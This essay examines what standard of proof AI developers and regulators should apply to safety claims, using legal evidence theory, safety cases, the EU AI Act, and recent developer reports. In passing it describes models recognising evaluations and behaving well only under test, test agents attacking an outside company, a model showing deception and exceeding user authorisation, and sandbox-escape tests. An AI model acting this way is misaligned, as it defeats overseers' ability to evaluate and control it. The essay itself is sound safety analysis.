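But a high probability may not be enough. In *The Probable and the Provable* (1977), the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagines a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 paid. There are no tickets, and nobody saw who climbed the fence. The organisers sue one spectator. He is 50.1% likely to have got in without paying, so on the balance of probabilities they should win. They could sue every spectator in turn and win each case, including the 499 against people who paid. This seems unjust. It would still seem unjust if 990 people had climbed the fence, which would make each spectator 99% likely to be one of them, although courts often rely on eyewitnesses who are right less often than that.

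In *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012) explain the difference by asking whether the evidence would have changed if the accusation had been false. If the spectator had paid, an eyewitness would probably not have reported seeing him on the fence, but the attendance figures would have looked the same. They call evidence that would have changed "sensitive". They think sensitivity matters because of incentives. If courts relied on attendance figures, paying at the gate would barely protect a spectator from losing in court, so the law would give him little reason to pay. They don't think courts should value sensitivity for its own sake, because that would mean accepting more wrong verdicts to satisfy a theory of knowledge.

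A test of the machine itself is sensitive evidence. If the kidney program had erred in 2% of cases, a test on 300 cases would have had a 99.8% chance of revealing at least one error. The attendance figures are more like a company's track record. Someone who approves a new program because 99% of the company's earlier programs were good would have had the same evidence if the new one had been bad.

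Developers use both kinds of evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) considers whether its models might be severely misaligned, with unnoticed harmful tendencies that affect their conduct in general. It claims that experience with earlier models suggests this is unlikely in the newer ones, but that experience would have been the same if a newer model had been misaligned. The report also relies on an assessment of the newer models themselves. This evidence is sensitive, unless a misaligned model recognises the tests and behaves well in them. Such evaluation awareness would make the test as uninformative about the model as the attendance figures were about the spectator, because the model would give the same results as a sound one.

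Still, the gatecrasher case does not show that purely statistical evidence about a machine is inadequate, because convicting a person is different from predicting a system's conduct. A court that finds against the spectator blames him for something he may not have done, and he can complain that nobody looked at his conduct. Someone deciding whether to release a model is making a prediction and blames nobody. Insurers predict claims from the records of similar customers, and a track record is likewise legitimate evidence about a new model.

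The incentive argument does apply to the people who build the machine. If a regulator approved each new model mainly on the company's record with older ones, the company would gain less by making the next one safe. The regulator therefore has a reason to insist on testing the model itself, even when the record would support an equally accurate prediction.

### Who has to prove it

If the evidence doesn't settle whether a system is good enough, the side with the burden of proof loses. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes Sean Heelan, who contrasts two positions on training AI agents. He describes OpenAI's default position as that the training must go ahead and the company will try to minimise incidents. He would expect the position to be that a company may train only if it can guarantee not to interfere with other people's systems.

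Developers can fairly answer a demand for certainty by saying that nobody can prove a negative, but this doesn't shift the burden of proof, because they can have evidence that a risk is very small without showing that it is zero. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a related point in an essay quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*: people can never reduce risks to precisely zero, but with the right choices they can make them very small.

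There are two good reasons to put the burden of proof on the developer of a dangerous system. First, the developer has the model, the training records and the internal tests, while objectors often have only what the developer publishes. Second, if a bad system would do 20 times as much harm as withholding a good one, the system should be released only when the probability that it is good is above about 95%, so someone who considers good and bad equally likely should withhold it. The second reason doesn't apply to a program that recommends films. A bad one does little harm, so an objector should have to show what is wrong with it.

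The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model is capable enough to pose systemic risks if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A developer who disagrees must supply the arguments, and the European Commission can reject them. Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice from 2025 or by other adequate means. Developers who follow the code commit to proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable, to justify that judgement in a report to the EU's AI Office, and to state when the justification would no longer hold.

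But the developer doesn't need the Commission's approval before release. The Commission can enforce these duties from August 2026, and much of the burden of proof then falls on it. It can fine a developer only if it finds that the developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently. It can demand measures against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". Neither the Act nor the code specifies how probable it must be that the risks are acceptable, and developers who follow the code largely define "acceptable" themselves.

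The duties may also begin too late. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company meets the EU's rules and a similar American law. It covers models that OpenAI has released, but only some risks from models it uses internally. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so while OpenAI was testing them.

In American courts, a plaintiff who wants an order to stop a company from doing something usually has to justify it. According to thezvi, Florida's attorney general asked in September 2026 for an emergency order to halt the development of ChatGPT until third parties had approved its guardrails. Florida would first have to persuade the court, but if it succeeded, the burden would be on OpenAI to win that approval.

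### How a safety case combines the evidence

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes safety cases as one way for developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough to build or release.

A safety case for the kidney program might start from the claim that it will allocate kidneys wrongly in at most 1% of cases at this hospital. A deductive proof shows that a rule layer blocks any kidney whose recorded blood group is incompatible with the patient's. A clean test on past cases puts an upper bound on the rate of other errors. A comparison of patient records supports the assumption that the test cases resemble those the program will handle, and a plan for weekly audits supports the claim that doctors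 will notice if this changes. The argument also has to cover the gaps between these pieces of evidence. For example, the rule layer can let through an incompatible kidney if a nurse enters the wrong blood group, so the safety case also needs evidence about data entry.

Such a case is weaker than its individual claims if it needs all of them to be true. If each of four necessary claims is 95% likely to be true, the probability that all four are true is about 81% if they are independent, and could be as low as 80% if they are not. To be 95% sure of the whole case, the hospital would need to be nearly 99% sure of each claim. Safeguards that back each other up are more reliable together than individually, because harm occurs only if all of them fail. But they may share a weakness, as the separately written programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment did.

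In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed that a type which had flown for decades was safe, and used the case to document that conclusion instead of testing it.

The reasoning in an argument can also be sound when a fact it depends on is false. Anthropic has classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that for 11 months, until April 2026, these classifiers weren't running on conversations with contractors. A reviewer who read only the argument for relying on them could have found every step convincing.

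Engineers can list the ways a railway signal might fail, but it is harder to list every danger of an AI system. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) notes that traditional safety cases for aircraft and nuclear plants rely on clear system boundaries, stable designs and known ways of failing, which generative and agentic AI systems lack. For example, few people before July 2026 would have listed the possibility that hundreds of test agents would organise an attack on an outside company.

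### What developers claim

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI called this "an aspirational north star" because it doubted that anyone could yet make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aviation.

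The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that, under the guidelines, developers should track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds at which this blocks further progress. They should also keep unalterable records of what agents do and have a monitor that can pause a run automatically. The guidelines cover only training with reinforcement learning, not the use or release of the finished model. According to thezvi, they also call for recorded dissents and for approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. He thinks these measures together would be a great improvement but would not make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, and he worries about relying on lists of known risks.

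OpenAI describes a safety case as comprehensive, structured and based on evidence. This specifies the form of the argument but doesn't set a standard of proof. Without one, three executives could all approve a run even if one was 99% sure it was safe and another was 60% sure.

By November, OpenAI had gone further. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company has introduced safety cases and now requires "stronger evidence of aligned behavior" throughout training. A model must pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and another before release. The reviewers consider whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the sandboxes. This test is sensitive because a weak sandbox would be more likely to fail it. But "stronger" only means stronger than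 what OpenAI accepted before, and asking whether protections are sufficient doesn't settle how sure the reviewers must be that they are.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" and refers to the August *Risk Report* for the reasons. The Next Web notes that the report covers the period to 15 July, more than two months before Opus 5.5 came out. Applying its rating to the new model therefore depends partly on how similar that model is to the older ones. Such comparisons can hide a gradual decline. If ten successive models each err 5% more often than the last, and testers judge each to be about as safe as its predecessor, the tenth errs 63% more often than the model before the first.

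Of the documents discussed here, the *Risk Report* comes closest to a full safety case. It argues from eight claims, several of which include a likelihood in words. It rates hidden, severe and pervasive misalignment as "very unlikely", on four grounds that each support only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Weaker grounds can together support a stronger conclusion if they are independent. Suppose each ground is three times as probable if the model is sound as if it is misaligned. Four independent grounds then reduce an even chance of misalignment to about 1%. But if any misaligned model that produced one of them would produce all four, the chance falls only to 25%. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which could make several of the grounds fail together.

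Anthropic also claims that catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. If "very unlikely" means 5% and "somewhat likely" means 60%, there is a 2% chance that such misalignment exists and the safeguards would not prevent a catastrophe. Under the threshold formula, that risk is acceptable only if the catastrophe would be less than 49 times as bad as withholding a good model. If "very unlikely" instead means 0.1%, the limit is about 2,500 times. Both readings are natural, and neither would justify risking a catastrophe a million times as bad as withholding a good model.

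The rating had been "very low" earlier in the year. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to increased uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic may therefore have become less sure about its models without concluding that they behave much worse. A one-word risk rating combines how well the models are expected to behave with how strong the evidence is, so readers can't tell which standard of proof it meets.

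The Opus 5.5 system card reports that Anthropic has not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, a way of getting round the model's most important safeguards. This is weak evidence unless we know how hard the testers looked. Anthropic was more cautious about weapons. It judged that Fable 5.1 could not replace the rare experts needed to develop novel ones, but held that judgement "with some uncertainty" and kept the previous model's safeguards in place.

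Outside review of the *Risk Report* has been limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relatively lightweight. They based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions. Reviewers with that access can find flaws in the reasoning, but they can't check whether every safeguard in the report is running. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes expect future reviews to have different terms.

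Release decisions can show what standard a company applies. According to 80,000 Hours, testers told OpenAI that they could not tell whether GPT-6 Astra was safe, partly because it recognised about half of the tests, and OpenAI released it anyway. 80,000 Hours uses this example to argue that companies can't slow down on their own, and OpenAI may have relied on other evidence. A few weeks later, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its tests found more deception and more cases where the model exceeded what users had authorised. If both accounts are right, OpenAI cancelled a release when it had evidence of a fault, but not when testers were unsure whether the model was safe. That standard puts the burden of proof on whoever objects to a release, which is the opposite of what OpenAI now proposes for training.

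InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report from December, describes a newer proposal by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model was about to cross an agreed limit on its capabilities. For the first limit, they would mainly have to show that people can still monitor the model. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, but Altman and Brockman leave open who would enforce the requirement. They also want to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI calculates its published values with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them, and a developer could influence whether it ever has to prove anything.
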